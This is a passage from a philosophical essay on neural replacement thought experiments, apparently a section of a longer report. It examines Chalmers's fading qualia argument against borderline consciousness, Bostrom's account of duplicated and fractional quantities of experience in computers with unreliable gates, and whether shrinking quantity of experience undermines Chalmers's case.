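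Schwitzgebel also argues directly for borderline cases of consciousness. Either nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line separates conscious systems from the rest, or there are borderline cases. He sets aside the first two options and considers the sharp line. If consciousness arrived suddenly and fully, as ice forms when water freezes, we would expect many abilities to appear with it. But abilities vary almost continuously across animal species, and people waking from anaesthesia pass through various intermediate states. If little else changed when consciousness arrived, consciousness would hardly affect what an animal does. The line might instead mark the arrival of a tiny amount of experience, but Schwitzgebel asks which animal would have only that much. It would be odd if a lizard with complex eyes had a visual experience consisting of one grey dot.

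Chalmers can avoid this problem because he is willing to consider that experience is nearly everywhere. Schwitzgebel notes that reasoning about ever simpler sensory systems led Chalmers to take seriously the idea that even a thermostat has some experience. Schwitzgebel's own argument assumes a mainstream naturalism that excludes this option. It also concerns animals that differ in complexity, whereas Joe is as complex as Dave. A functionalist could therefore accept that a snail is borderline conscious and still say that Joe clearly sees red.

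That reply does not defeat Mogensen's objection, because he is defending biological theories against an argument meant to refute them. If borderline cases are possible at all, a biological theorist may say that Joe is one. Mogensen adds that what counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so assuming that consciousness has a sharp boundary comes close to begging the question. This charge is a little too strong, because Antony and Simon reach their conclusion without assuming anything about silicon, and a person may use it against a biological theory as long as they apply it to other theories too.

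In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), Antony argues that if our concept of consciousness is both sharp and correct, then common versions of functionalism and dualism are false, and so is the theory that experiences are brain states, because all of them connect consciousness with complex physical or functional properties.

A dualist may have special reasons to accept a sharp boundary anyway. Goff (2014) argues in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism* that orthodox property dualists must accept one if they think vagueness comes from language. In a doctoral dissertation, Perkins argues that strong forms of dualism rule out borderline consciousness. But the fading qualia argument is also meant to persuade physicalists. If it needed dualism to exclude borderline cases, it would give physicalists who hold biological theories no reason to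 accept its conclusion.

Hall's *Is consciousness vague?* (2023) criticizes Antony and Simon on different grounds, mainly the logic of vagueness and its relation to what people can know. Tye, who finds borderline consciousness inconceivable, proposes a compromise. He argues that all matter has a basic ingredient of consciousness, which has no borderline cases, and that matter is conscious when it is arranged in the right way. But whether a particular animal has the right arrangement can be unclear, so his view still allows animals that are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not.

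### A dilemma about holism

Mogensen thinks holism is the more disputable of his two assumptions, because one can reject it without begging the question against biological theories. But he thinks it leaves defenders of the fading qualia argument with a dilemma.

Chalmers accepts phenomenal holism, with some caveats, and defended it with Bayne in 2003. He need not accept neural holism, because he does not believe that experiences are patterns of brain activity. But his opponents do believe this, and together with phenomenal holism it implies neural holism, which is the assumption they need to answer him. He would therefore have to find some other fault in their position.

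Other defenders of the argument may reject holism because of local theories of perception such as Lamme's, on which a visual experience does not need brain-wide activity. But Mogensen thinks these theories also cast doubt on the introspection premise. This side of the dilemma is weaker, because someone could accept Lamme's theory and still believe that healthy people do not describe bright colours when they see none.

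Block combines a biological theory of consciousness with a local one, so he cannot use Mogensen's reply. He has to accept that a patient whose visual neurons are all silicon might be conscious but blind, and unaware of being blind. He is willing to accept this because he rejects the introspection premise anyway.

Mogensen concedes there may be ways to escape the dilemma, and mentions Lee, whose case against holism does not depend on a local theory. A reader persuaded by Lee could keep the introspection premise and use the patient with silicon visual areas against biological theories. Mogensen thinks his version of holism is weak enough to avoid Lee's objections, but he does not argue for this in detail.

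## Bostrom's computer with unreliable parts

On Mogensen's account, a half-silicon patient may be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a different intermediate case in *Quantity of experience*. He argues that a system could have less than one whole experience even if every colour and sound in it were as vivid as usual. He starts by asking how many experiences two identical brains have, then reaches this idea by considering computers.

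### Two brains in the same state

Suppose two brains match down to the last atom, and either one alone would have a certain experience. If both exist, there may be two experiences that feel exactly alike, which Bostrom calls Duplication, or a single experience that both brains produce, which he calls Unification. He sets aside whether there would be one person or two, because one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two people might share one.

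Bostrom argues that the dispute between Duplication and Unification is more than verbal, even for physicalists who agree on what the atoms are doing, because it affects how people should act. If Duplication is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds another severe pain, which is a strong moral reason not to do it. Under Unification the copy adds no pain, so someone who cares only about pleasure and pain has no reason to object. Unification also implies that torturing a person adds no pain if some other brain happens to be in exactly the state that the torture would produce. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that the existence of this other brain could make the torture any less wrong.

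The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, which Bostrom thought quite likely given the cosmological data of the time. Random processes have some tiny chance of producing a human brain in any possible state, so in an infinite universe every such state would occur somewhere, whatever anyone did. If Unification were true, every possible pain would therefore exist, so nobody could cause or prevent one.

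Bostrom's other argument is about evidence. The cosmic background radiation, a faint glow left over from the early universe, has a temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will still read 3.1 because of an instrument fault or a delusion. Suppose one reading in a million is wrong in this way. On Duplication, if the true temperature is 2.7, then 999,999 in a million of these experiences are of reading 2.7. If the true temperature is 3.1, only one in a million is of reading 2.7. Someone who reads 2.7 therefore has evidence favouring 2.7 over 3.1 by about a million to one.

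On Unification, each fully specific experience exists exactly once. There are presumably as many possible experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, so both kinds would be equally common whatever the temperature, and neither reading would be evidence of the temperature. If there were more possible experiences of reading 2.7, they would be more common even if the temperature were 3.1, so the reading would still not be evidence of the temperature.

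An infinite universe still raises difficulties under Duplication. One more pain does not make an infinite total larger, and comparing how common two experiences are requires an extra rule when both occur infinitely often. But under Duplication, a torturer does bring about a pain that would not otherwise have existed. A defender of Unification would need another way to explain why torture is wrong and why instruments are informative, and Bostrom expects any such explanation to be less natural.

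Unification also conflicts with intuition. If it were true, a person's brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that occurs nowhere else in the universe, and stop at 10:34. *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* describes a similar intuition in favour of Duplication, that copying a mind, its history and its surroundings in a distant part of the universe would exactly double the number of minds. The paper adds that functionalism certainly seems to imply that there would be at least two.

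### One novel, two copies

Arnold Zuboff, the only philosopher Bostrom found who had taken a side, defended Unification. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) imagines a person's brain at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other, with a scientist feeding both the same signals. The scientist swaps a quarter of one brain with the matching quarter of the other, too fast to disturb the activity in either. Surely the person has not moved to the other end of the table with that quarter.

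The same seems true when the scientist exchanges the remaining quarters one by one. But by then all the matter has changed places, just as if the scientist had swapped the two brains whole, in which case the person would have moved. Zuboff finds it implausible that exchanging the matter in quarters rather than all at once could make such a difference. He concludes that there was a single experience and a single subject all along, present equally in both brains.

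Zuboff compares an experience to a novel. A bookshop with two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* has only one novel and one Huck, and cutting both copies down the spine and swapping the halves would not change the novel. Many would count it against his view that, if a meteorite kills someone who is partway through reading a sentence, their reading continues wherever in the universe a duplicate of them is still reading, but Zuboff welcomes this consequence.

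Bostrom replies that the exchange is no argument against Duplication. At every moment there are two lumps of brain matter, each with its own experience. There are two experiences whether the brains have swapped places or only swapped their matter. Zuboff says people ordinarily think of the two experiences as being like two ashtrays of the same design on a coffee table. If someone swapped the ashtrays chip by chip, it might be unclear at the end which was which, but there would have been two throughout.

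Zuboff also argues statistically. Someone who finds a thousand coins on the floor, all heads up, should suspect that they are double-headed, because fair coins would almost never land that way. On the usual view of persons, each of us exists only because the right pattern and the right matter happened to come together, which was just as unlikely. Zuboff concludes that the particular matter cannot have been necessary. Even if this is right, the argument concerns which person someone is. Both bodies might belong to one person who has two indistinguishable experiences, so the argument gives no reason to prefer Unification.

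### Splitting a wire

Bostrom accepts Duplication and then asks at what point one experience becomes two. To keep things simple, he assumes a weak form of computationalism, on which a powerful enough computer running a suitable, very complex program would in fact have experiences, though this need not be a necessary truth. The program simulates both a mind and its virtual world, so two copies that start alike stay alike. He notes that his examples could also be told with brains in vats.

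He starts with a single copper wire in the computer and changes it in four steps:

1. Signals pass along the wire as the program runs.
2. An imaginary plane divides the wire lengthwise, and no current happens to cross it.
3. An engineer slides a thin sheet of insulation into the plane.
4. The engineer cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves far apart, adjusting the power so that each computer has the original current and voltage.

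The engineer does the same to every other wire, memory register and logic gate. The process begins with one computer and one experience and ends with two computers, so by Duplication there are then two experiences. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and moving the halves apart should not matter if they already work independently. The extra experience must therefore arise when the insulation goes in.

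This result is surprising because the current in Bostrom's example flows the same way before and after the insulation is added. The insulation changes only what would happen under other conditions. Without it, if something blocked the upper half of the wire, the current would flow through the lower half. With it, each half conducts or fails independently, and the two computers could respond to different inputs. Bostrom concludes that something like these facts about what would happen must help determine how many minds there are.

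Chalmers similarly requires that a system respond to different inputs in the right way to realize an organization, not just pass through the right states. Bostrom adds that Colin Klein's account, which appeals to dispositions (what a component is apt to do), gives the same result. The two halves of an uninsulated wire have no separate dispositions to conduct or block a signal, but the insulation gives each half its own.

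The need for insulation also bears on a problem for people who count experiences by counting physical systems. *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, a chapter for a volume edited by Geoffrey Lee and Adam Pautz, argues that physicalists can hardly avoid the absurd result that near each person there are many conscious subjects with more or less the same experiences. A brain minus one neuron, for example, seems almost as good a candidate for having experiences as the whole brain. By Bostrom's standard, the two are not insulated from each other and so should not count as two. But the chapter anticipates this kind of escape, arguing that even if the near-copies are not conscious, they are in a state that differs only trivially from consciousness and may matter almost as much morally.

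### Two ways to double an experience in part

The engineer can also add the insulation gradually, one component at a time, which is Bostrom's Case 1. At first, each pair of doubled gates feeds into a shared wire before the next pair, so the engineer has doubled only single operations, which are far too simple to support an experience. As the insulated stretches become longer and stay in place for more of the run, one of them will be large enough that it would have had an experience on its own. Part of the experience then exists twice. If the program simulates someone with a headache watching basketball, there might be two headaches but only one visual experience of the players. Bostrom sees no special puzzle here, because each part of the experience exists either once or twice.

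In Case 2, the engineer puts a very thin sheet through all the components at once and then thickens it. Bostrom models an imperfect sheet as a set of devices, each of which lets a signal cross with probability P. The insulation is perfect when P is 0 and in effect absent when P is 1. If each device randomly opens or shuts just once and then stays that way, some parts of the computer are insulated and others are not, as in Case 1.

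In Case 2b, the devices instead choose repeatedly throughout the run. If P is large, many devices are open at any moment, and the two halves work as one computer. Every device could still stay shut for the whole run, but this would be an extraordinary coincidence. With P at one half, a single device stays shut for twenty choices in a row about once in a million tries, and the computer has a great many devices.

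On such a run, the two halves are as isolated as they would be with perfect insulation, which suggests that there are two experiences. But arguably a system runs a program only if it does so reliably, not if it goes through the right sequence of states by chance. Reliability comes in degrees, so doubling would too. Unlike in Case 1, every part of the experience would be doubled to the same degree. Bostrom asks whether there would then be, for example, 1.78 experiences.

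### An AND-gate that is right 99 times in 100

Anyone who finds the figure of 1.78 absurd might take it as a reason to reject Duplication after all. Bostrom replies that the same puzzle arises for one ordinary computer with unreliable parts. An AND-gate has two inputs and should give 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. Relay C in the three-part system from the start of the report is an AND-gate. One of Bostrom's unreliable gates behaves as follows:

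| Inputs | Chance of output 0 | Chance of output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A computer made of such parts will almost never run a long program correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 operations all come out right is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 4 in 100,000. For a billion operations, the chance has more than four million zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. An error-free run is still possible, and during one the computer passes through exactly the same states as a perfect computer. Bostrom asks whether the unreliable computer then has the experience that the perfect one would have.

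Bostrom thinks the answer depends on why the gates are unreliable. Each gate might contain a perfectly reliable core, plus a chance device that sometimes disables the core and produces a random output. If the device activates 2 percent of the time and its output is correct half of those times, the gate is correct 99 percent of the time. The core produces the correct output in 98 percent of cases, and the device produces it by chance in another 1 percent.

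In Bostrom's Case 2b(i), no chance device happens to come on during the run. Every core works normally, so the computer runs the program and has the whole experience, even though the devices could have come on.

On other lucky runs, which he calls Case 2b(ii), some devices come on but give the right outputs by accident. With the figures above, a flawless run of 1,000 operations would average about ten such accidents. Bostrom judges that the computer has only mimicked the program, because the cores it needed were disabled. That judgment seems harsh if there was only one accident in a billion operations. One could say instead that the computer ran all of the program except that one operation. But then part of the computation is missing, and any loss of experience would be a loss of parts, as in Case 1.

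Finally, in Case 2b(iii), the gates have no core and no chance device. The figure of 0.99 is a basic fact about how a gate responds, much as physicists usually take atomic decay to be fundamentally random. A gate that gives the right output is exercising the only disposition it has. We can't divide its outputs into those where it worked and those where it was merely lucky, so neither of the earlier verdicts applies.

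Bostrom imagines a range of these computers, from one with perfectly reliable gates to one whose gates ignore their inputs and are right only half the time. He considers only the runs on which every output is right. The perfectly reliable computer runs the program, and so do those very close to it, since the components of real computers aren't perfect either. The computer with purely random gates does not run the program, even if its outputs happen to match.

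The experience must disappear somewhere in between. It cannot disappear part by part, because all the gates are equally unreliable and there is no reason for one part of the experience to disappear before another. It might vanish all at once at an exact level of reliability, so that gates that are right 93 percent of the time support the whole experience and very slightly worse gates support none. Bostrom finds this implausible, much as Chalmers does when he defends the continuity premise. Bostrom concludes that the whole experience must be present to a smaller and smaller degree as the gates become less reliable.

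Bostrom holds that the character of the experience stays the same throughout, so red does not turn into a tepid pink. A computationalist can defend this by saying that what an experience is like depends on which program the computer runs. A program for someone who sees pale pink would go through different states, whereas on a lucky run this computer goes through the states of someone who sees bright red. This is a good but inconclusive reason to expect the red to stay bright. In the wire example, Bostrom lets what *would* have happened help determine how many experiences there are, and someone could ask why it should not also affect their character.

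### How much is 0.85 of a mind?

Bostrom suggests that one could describe a moderately unreliable computer as having a fraction of a mind, such as 0.85. He considers calling this the "intensity" of an experience but warns that the word is misleading, because an intense pain feels different from a mild one, whereas a pain with a quantity of 0.3 feels just like a pain with a quantity of 1. There is less pain in the sense that one person with a headache has less pain than two people with identical headaches have in total. On this way of counting, ten computers with 0.3 of a pain each contain as much pain as three people with one full pain each.

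Fractional amounts of experience are only partly comparable to whole-number ones. If one of two people in pain recovers, a pain has stopped, but if the amount of a pain falls from 1 to 0.3, no pain has stopped and nobody feels any better. Bostrom can answer that anyone who accepts Duplication already accepts that the amount of an experience can change while its character stays the same. He adds that an amount that can take any value, like the length of a stick, is not formally mysterious. Neither point shows that experience comes in fractional amounts, so the case for them depends on the example of the unreliable computer.

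Figures such as 0.85 and 1.78 are only illustrations. Bostrom says that the quantity of experience falls smoothly from one to zero as the parts become more random, but he gives no formula, and very different formulas would fit. If *p* is the probability that a gate is right, the quantity might be 2*p* − 1, which is 1 for perfect gates, 0 for purely random ones, and 0.98 for gates that are right 99 percent of the time. Or it might be the probability that the entire run comes out right, which is also 1 for perfect gates and practically 0 for random ones, but only 0.00004 for 1,000 operations with the 99 percent gates. The same lucky run would have nearly a whole experience by the first formula and almost none by the second. The second formula implies, oddly, that longer programs have less experience, but the thought experiment does not rule it out.

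Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) face the same problem in a later defence of fractional counting, *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*. They take a conscious subject to be a bundle of experiences that someone has together. They imagine learning that a global workspace of size 1,000 supports no subject and one of size 2,000 supports exactly one. If every size in between counted as a fraction of a subject, it would still be an open question whether the fraction rose in a straight line or along some curve. They admit it is not obvious what could make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction. But they say they have never seen a well-developed argument against fractional subjects from anyone with a naturalistic view of consciousness.

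### A fraction or no definite answer

Bostrom mentions the alternative that it may be indeterminate whether a moderately unreliable computer runs the program at all. Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish this indeterminacy from a fractional number of subjects. A count of exactly 0.3589 subjects is definite, but a system could also have neither definitely no subject nor definitely one, without any fraction being correct.

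Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue only that the count need not be a definite whole number, and leave open which of these explanations is right. They find that other philosophers are usually more willing to accept indeterminacy than fractions. Integrated information theory allows neither, because its mathematics always gives a whole number of subjects. Schwitzgebel thinks this makes the theory implausible, because a tiny change in structure could then change the number by an arbitrarily large amount.

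Bostrom thinks fractions would be useful even if the facts were indeterminate. Our ordinary concept of a mind may be too imprecise to settle the case of the unreliable computer, and we could refine it so that it does. He says this refinement would be purely theoretical for now but could matter ethically if someone built such systems.

If fractions of a mind are just a more exact way of describing the computer, this reply does not show that the computer definitely has an experience that feels like a whole one. Bostrom needs that stronger claim if 0.3 of a pain is to feel exactly like a pain. Replacing the word "bald" with a count of hairs would likewise describe people's heads more exactly without settling whether a man with rather little hair was bald.

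Schwitzgebel and Nelson do not support the stronger claim. When people object that they cannot imagine being a fraction of a subject, Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply, as Schwitzgebel did about borderline consciousness, that there is nothing definite to imagine. But on Bostrom's view, a computer with 0.3 of a headache has a definite experience that is easy to imagine, because it is just like an ordinary headache.

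### Other degrees of consciousness

Philosophers also disagree about whether consciousness comes in degrees. In *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, Lee and Mankowitz argue that it makes sense to ask whether some creatures are "more conscious" than others. They are responding to critics who say it does not, because the word "conscious" does not allow degrees in the way that "tall" does. Andrew Y. Lee goes further in *Degrees of Consciousness*, where he rejects the most prominent objections to the view that consciousness has degrees. He argues that whether it does depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and that most theories imply that it does.

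Someone could accept this without accepting Bostrom's quantities, because consciousness can vary in other ways. *Dimensions of animal consciousness* lists five ways it may differ between species: how rich perception is, how rich an animal's evaluations are, how well experience is integrated at one time, how well it is integrated across time, and how far the animal is conscious of itself. The paper concludes that no single scale ranks species as more or less conscious. Two computers running the same program for a mind could match in all five respects and still differ in Bostrom's quantity.

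Bostrom warns against using familiar cases as evidence for fractional minds. When people fall asleep or go under anaesthesia, their experience may break into fragments that become briefer, fewer and more diffuse until nothing is left. The quantity of experience might also decrease, but these cases do not show this because its character changes at the same time. The same problem arises with infants, other animals and our prehuman ancestors. He therefore relies on imagined computers, where he can keep the program the same and vary only the reliability of the parts.

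## Less experience of the same quality: Bostrom's objection applied to Joe

Bostrom ends his paper by applying the idea of fractional quantities of experience to Chalmers's operation. Suppose that Joe, halfway along the series, has half as much experience as Dave. The uniforms still look bright red to him, similar shades still look different, and his head throbs as badly as Dave's. But he has less of this experience, as a computer with unreliable parts might.

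By the belief premise, Joe believes that the uniforms look bright red to him, and on Bostrom's account he is right. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom points out that the character of Joe's experience has not changed, so Joe is not strangely failing to notice a change in it. Chalmers's Joe sees a tepid pink and Searle's patient is amazed to find himself going blind, but Bostrom's Joe sees no new colours and has no new feelings. The introspection premise can therefore be true even though Joe has less experience than Dave.

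Joe might still be wrong about how much experience his brain produces. If Dave believes that his brain produces one whole experience, Joe believes the same about his, which produces only half of one. Bostrom does not discuss this mistake, but his view implies that nobody can tell by introspection how much experience they have. In his thought experiment, one experience becomes two when the engineer slides insulation into the wires of a conscious computer, and the simulated person cannot detect the change.

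The objection targets the two-outcomes premise, that experience either vanishes in one step or first becomes dimmer and poorer. If experience can instead shrink in quantity, Chalmers cannot argue from an isomorph without experience to a Joe who is wrong about his colours. Bostrom says his point "merely undermines one argument" for the principle of organizational invariance, which might well be plausible on other grounds. He doesn't claim that the quantity of experience would fall if chips replaced neurons.

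### Bright red until the last neuron

A remark Chalmers made in 1995 seems to rule out Bostrom's possibility. Chalmers wrote that experiences presumably stop being bright before they vanish, and that the subtle distinctions between them also go before the end. If every distinction lasted until they all vanished together, this would be another case of sudden disappearance. Bostrom quotes the passage leading up to this remark but stops just before it, and he does not answer it.

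In a footnote, Mogensen raises a similar difficulty as a dilemma about the end of the series. If a fall in quantity always preserves the quality of experience, Robot has an experience like Dave's, so Robot is conscious and Chalmers was right. If it preserves quality only until the final replacement, the next-to-last system sees bright red uniforms and Robot sees nothing. Experience would then disappear suddenly, which Chalmers dismisses as a possibility, and Mogensen notes that Bostrom never objects to that dismissal.

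A defender of Bostrom has an answer that neither Bostrom nor Chalmers gives. We can divide Dave's brain into ten equal parts and suppose that replacing each part removes a tenth of the quantity of his experience. The table compares this with the two outcomes Chalmers considered, using the imaginary vividness scale from 0 to 100. For sudden loss, we assume that the sixth replacement causes the loss.

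| Parts replaced | Sudden loss | Fading | Shrinking quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 experience, vividness 100 | 1 experience, vividness 100 | 1 experience, vividness 100 |
| 5 | 1 experience, vividness 100 | 1 experience, vividness 50 | 0.5 of an experience, vividness 100 |
| 6 | none | 1 experience, vividness 40 | 0.4 of an experience, vividness 100 |
| 9 | none | 1 experience, vividness 10 | 0.1 of an experience, vividness 100 |
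| 10 | none | none | none |

In the last column, the tenth replacement lowers the quantity from 0.1 to 0, a drop no larger than any other. If the surgeon replaces 100 billion neurons one at a time, each replacement, including the last, removes one hundred-billionth of an experience, so the quantity never drops suddenly.

This also answers Chalmers's remark, in which he considered only how bright and varied an experience is. If nothing else declines, an experience that stays bright and varied until the end must disappear all at once. But if its quantity has been falling throughout, almost all of it has disappeared before the last step.

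### Has the jump only moved?

A critic can reply that the jump now occurs in quality instead of quantity. The patient with one neuron left sees the uniforms as brightly as Dave does, but Robot does not see them at all. Rich experience therefore seems to vanish in one tiny step, which the continuity premise rules out.

Which premise Bostrom has to reject depends on what "rich" means. If an experience is rich whenever it is bright and varied, his series is a case of sudden vanishing, and he has to reject the continuity premise. If a rich experience also needs a substantial quantity, he can accept the continuity premise but has to reject the two-outcomes premise. One premise fails on either reading if his series is possible, so his objection depends on whether Chalmers's reasons against sudden disappearance apply to the series.

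Chalmers's objections to sudden disappearance mostly do not apply to Bostrom's series. Chalmers objected that any point at which experience vanished, such as 50 or 25 percent neural, would be arbitrary, but here it vanishes at a non-arbitrary point, when no neurons are left. He also objected to a discontinuity in the laws of nature, but the quantity of experience here depends continuously on the number of neurons. Finally, he proposed dividing the crucial neuron into smaller and smaller parts. In an ordinary case of sudden loss, this does not remove the problem, because a whole experience still vanishes when the surgeon replaces some tiny part. In Bostrom's series, the amount that vanishes in the last step shrinks with the size of the parts. The surgeon could still make bright red come and go by switching the last neuron, but it would be only a hundred-billionth of an experience.

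Similarly, the water in a draining bath can stay at 40 degrees until the last drop has gone, and then there is no water to have a temperature. Nobody thinks this requires a strange law, because the amount of water falls smoothly. Bostrom likewise compares the quantity of experience to the length of a stick. An oak stick remains oak as someone saws it shorter, until none of it is left.

The last hundred-billionth of Joe's experience may matter more than the last drop of bathwater, because it contains the whole basketball game, as bright and loud as ever. In this case, as in Chalmers's fading series, some replacement takes a patient from having an experience to having none. Chalmers can tolerate this because the last experience in his series is extremely faint, so little is lost. Bostrom can say the same only if a tiny quantity of vivid experience also counts as little.

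Bostrom finds it implausible that a computer could go from having all of its phenomenology to having none because its parts became infinitesimally more random. But on his view, a computer whose gates are barely better than random has the whole experience in a tiny quantity, and one whose gates are completely random has none. He therefore has to say that losing this tiny quantity is not a radical change. In a footnote, he allows that every system may either have experience or lack it, even if nobody can find the dividing line, and he insists only that systems with experience can have different amounts of it.

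Someone who thinks that experience requires brain activity may also doubt that a single living neuron among 100 billion chips is enough for any experience. They could suppose that the quantity of experience reaches zero while a fifth of the neurons are still in place. Each replacement before that point would remove one eighty-billionth of an experience, so there would still be no jump. Chalmers would point out that a fifth looks arbitrary, but ordinary matter has similar thresholds. An iron magnet gradually loses its magnetization as it heats up and has none left above about 770 degrees Celsius. However, physicists can explain that temperature by the way iron atoms interact, and nobody has a comparable explanation for a fifth.

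### Why would the quantity fall?

More seriously, Bostrom's reason for believing in fractional quantities does not apply to Joe. Bostrom's computer had a fraction of an experience because its gates were unreliable. Joe's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replaced, so if quantity depends on reliability, Joe has as much experience as Dave.

Joe might even have more experience after the replacement, because neurons are noisy and chips could be more reliable. Suppose the quantity of experience is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that a part responds correctly. Replacing neurons that respond correctly 98 percent of the time with chips that do so 99 percent of the time would raise the quantity from 0.96 to 0.98.

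Bostrom also assumed, to keep his examples simple, that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious. On that assumption, Robot has a whole experience. People who think silicon cannot support experience reject the assumption, so they can use Bostrom's idea of a fractional experience but not his argument for it. His argument is also compatible with the principle, which allows a computer with unreliable gates and one with reliable gates to have different amounts of experience because they are not functional isomorphs.

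The unreliable computer also differs from Joe in its beliefs. Chalmers made a related point in reply to Mark Bishop, who had turned the fading argument against him in 2002. Mallah describes the exchange in *The partial brain thought experiment*. Bishop imagined replacing a conscious computer's components, one by one, with dummies that run through a fixed sequence of states whatever their inputs. If experience cannot fade or suddenly vanish, the final system of dummies must be conscious. Chalmers replied that these replacements plausibly destroy the system's beliefs as they proceed, and that the fading argument works only where beliefs stay the same.

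Randomness in the gates presumably has a similar effect. As the computer becomes less reliable, it becomes less clear that it runs the program for a mind, and therefore that it has that mind's beliefs. Its experience and its beliefs decline together. Joe keeps all of Dave's beliefs, so Bostrom's computer is not an example of how Joe's experience could shrink.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson's defence of fractional subjects has the same limitation, because their examples vary a system's organization, while the surgeon changes only the material of Joe's brain. They imagine a system that starts without a brain and gradually becomes conscious, such as an embryo or an increasingly sophisticated computer. They argue that it would be surprising if a conscious subject appeared all at once while the underlying structure changed smoothly. On the global workspace theory, for example, a piece of information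 might be available to only 85 percent of the processes that could use it. But in Joe's brain, information reaches as many processes as it does in Dave's.

### A law about living tissue

An objector who wants to apply Bostrom's idea to Joe therefore needs a separate law that connects the quantity of experience with neural tissue, and Bostrom does not propose one.

If the law made quantity depend on the *amount* of living tissue, it would fit badly with Bostrom's example of the split wire. After the engineer separates the two halves, each computer contains half of the original copper but has one whole experience. If someone could split every neuron in a brain in the same way and get two working brains, Bostrom's reasoning implies two whole experiences, while a law about the amount of tissue implies two half experiences.

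The objector could instead propose that quantity depends on the *share* of the brain that is living tissue. Two small brains made entirely of neurons would then have one whole experience each, and Joe would have half of one. This avoids the conflict, but the objector also has to decide what happens when the surgeon doesn't choose neurons at random.

Suppose that a fifth of Dave's neurons process vision and the surgeon replaces exactly those. If the share of living tissue in each area determines the quantity of the corresponding part of experience, Joe has no visual experience and a full experience of the shouting. He is conscious and blind but believes that he sees. The objection was meant to avoid this kind of mistake, so the objector has to say that the share of living tissue in the whole brain determines the quantity of every part. Joe would then have 0.8 of each part of Dave's experience,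 including the bright red, although every component that processes colour is silicon. Mogensen's neural holism has a similar consequence, which is awkward for anyone who began by doubting that silicon could support experience.

Bostrom's computer avoided this problem because every gate was equally unreliable, so there was no reason for one part of the experience to disappear before another. Joe's case is different because a surgeon always operates on a particular part of the brain.

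Mallah suggests that an opponent of functionalism could accept the loss of parts and say that only the part of the brain that is not artificial gives rise to consciousness, so that experience becomes more and more partial. He illustrates this with a brain in which some components are removed and not replaced, but the rest still receive the signals that the missing ones would have sent. An intact brain might think that 23 plus 45 equals 68, with nothing to carry. A brain without the components for the last digit might think only that "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_", also with nothing to carry, and have no sense that anything was missing.

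Mallah adds that a partial brain that has lost its visual system but kept the components that support beliefs about experience will believe that it sees. He concludes that a conscious system can be wrong about its own experience, so his proposal requires rejecting the introspection premise. His partial brains are not isomorphs of the original, which makes them weaker evidence about Joe than he suggests. Chalmers limits the premise to beings whose thinking is unimpaired, and a brain that has lost half of a sum may not qualify.

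An objector does not have to prove that a law about living tissue is true, only that Chalmers left out a possibility. But how much the objection weakens his argument depends on how plausible the law is. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that silicon isomorphs lack experience, and a one-in-five chance that, if they do, experience would shrink in quantity along the series. Chalmers then persuades her that fading and sudden loss are impossible. This leaves 50 percent for conscious isomorphs and 10 percent for shrinking quantity, so her estimate that silicon isomorphs lack experience should fall to about 17 percent. If she had put the chance of shrinking quantity at four in five, her estimate would have fallen only to 44 percent. The lower chance of shrinking quantity seems more reasonable, since nobody has given an independent reason to believe in a law of this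 kind.

### What Joe's half a headache amounts to

Some readers will doubt that the idea of half a headache makes sense if it hurts just as much as a whole one. Bostrom again answers by comparing one person in pain with two. He adds that if we want to talk about subjects, we should perhaps say that they come in fractions too.

It is harder to accept that Joe has a fraction of an experience than that an unreliable computer does. By the belief premise, Joe thinks, plans and talks exactly as Dave does, so he is one whole thinker. If he has half an experience and is therefore half a subject, his head contains different numbers of thinkers and subjects.

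Bostrom explained the difference between one experience and two partly by its ethical consequences, and we can ask about those of a fraction of an experience too. Suppose that a surgeon replaces 99 percent of the neurons of a patient with a headache, and that the quantity of his pain falls from 1 to 0.01. If we simply add up pain, she has done 99 percent as much good as she would have by curing the headache. But the patient says that it hurts as much as before, which is true on Bostrom's account, and he would probably still want it treated.

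This case bears on Mogensen's dilemma. If the remaining hundredth of a headache matters only a hundredth as much as a whole one, then the last replacement takes away almost nothing, and the answer from equal steps succeeds. If it matters nearly as much as a whole headache because it feels the same, then the last replacement takes away something important, and calling the step small is misleading. Anyone who uses Bostrom's objection should therefore be willing to tell the patient that his pain is now a minor problem.

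The quantity of experience could also matter as evidence. Bostrom holds that having an experience is evidence for a theory partly because the experience is more common under that theory than under its rivals. Suppose Dave and Joe are at identical games, neither knows which of them he is, and Joe has half as much experience as Dave. If fractions of an experience count in proportion, each should think there is a two-in-three chance that he is Dave.

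But suppose that each then accepts a bet at those odds, risking $2 to win $1 if he is Dave. Dave wins $1 and Joe loses $2, so together they are $1 poorer. They would break even only at even odds, as if Joe counted as one whole person. Bostrom does not consider such bets, and betting money may be the wrong test of how much experience there is. Still, the example shows that his comparison with two people in pain does not settle how to use fractions in reasoning.

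### Why the switch does not help

Chalmers's other argument relies on a switch between a neural and a silicon circuit. It cannot be used to detect a change in quantity, because it requires two systems whose experiences differ enough for a person who had both to notice. If the circuit makes up a tenth of the brain, flipping the switch might take Dave's quantity of experience from 1 to 0.9 and back. The apple would look vivid red to him the whole time, whereas in Chalmers's version of the argument against absent qualia, experience goes from vivid to tepid and back.

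Chalmers could deal with very mild colour inversions by replacing the whole colour area at once, but replacing more at once does not help when only the quantity of experience changes. A fall in quantity from 1 to 0.1 is no easier to notice than a fall from 1 to 0.9, because neither changes how anything looks.

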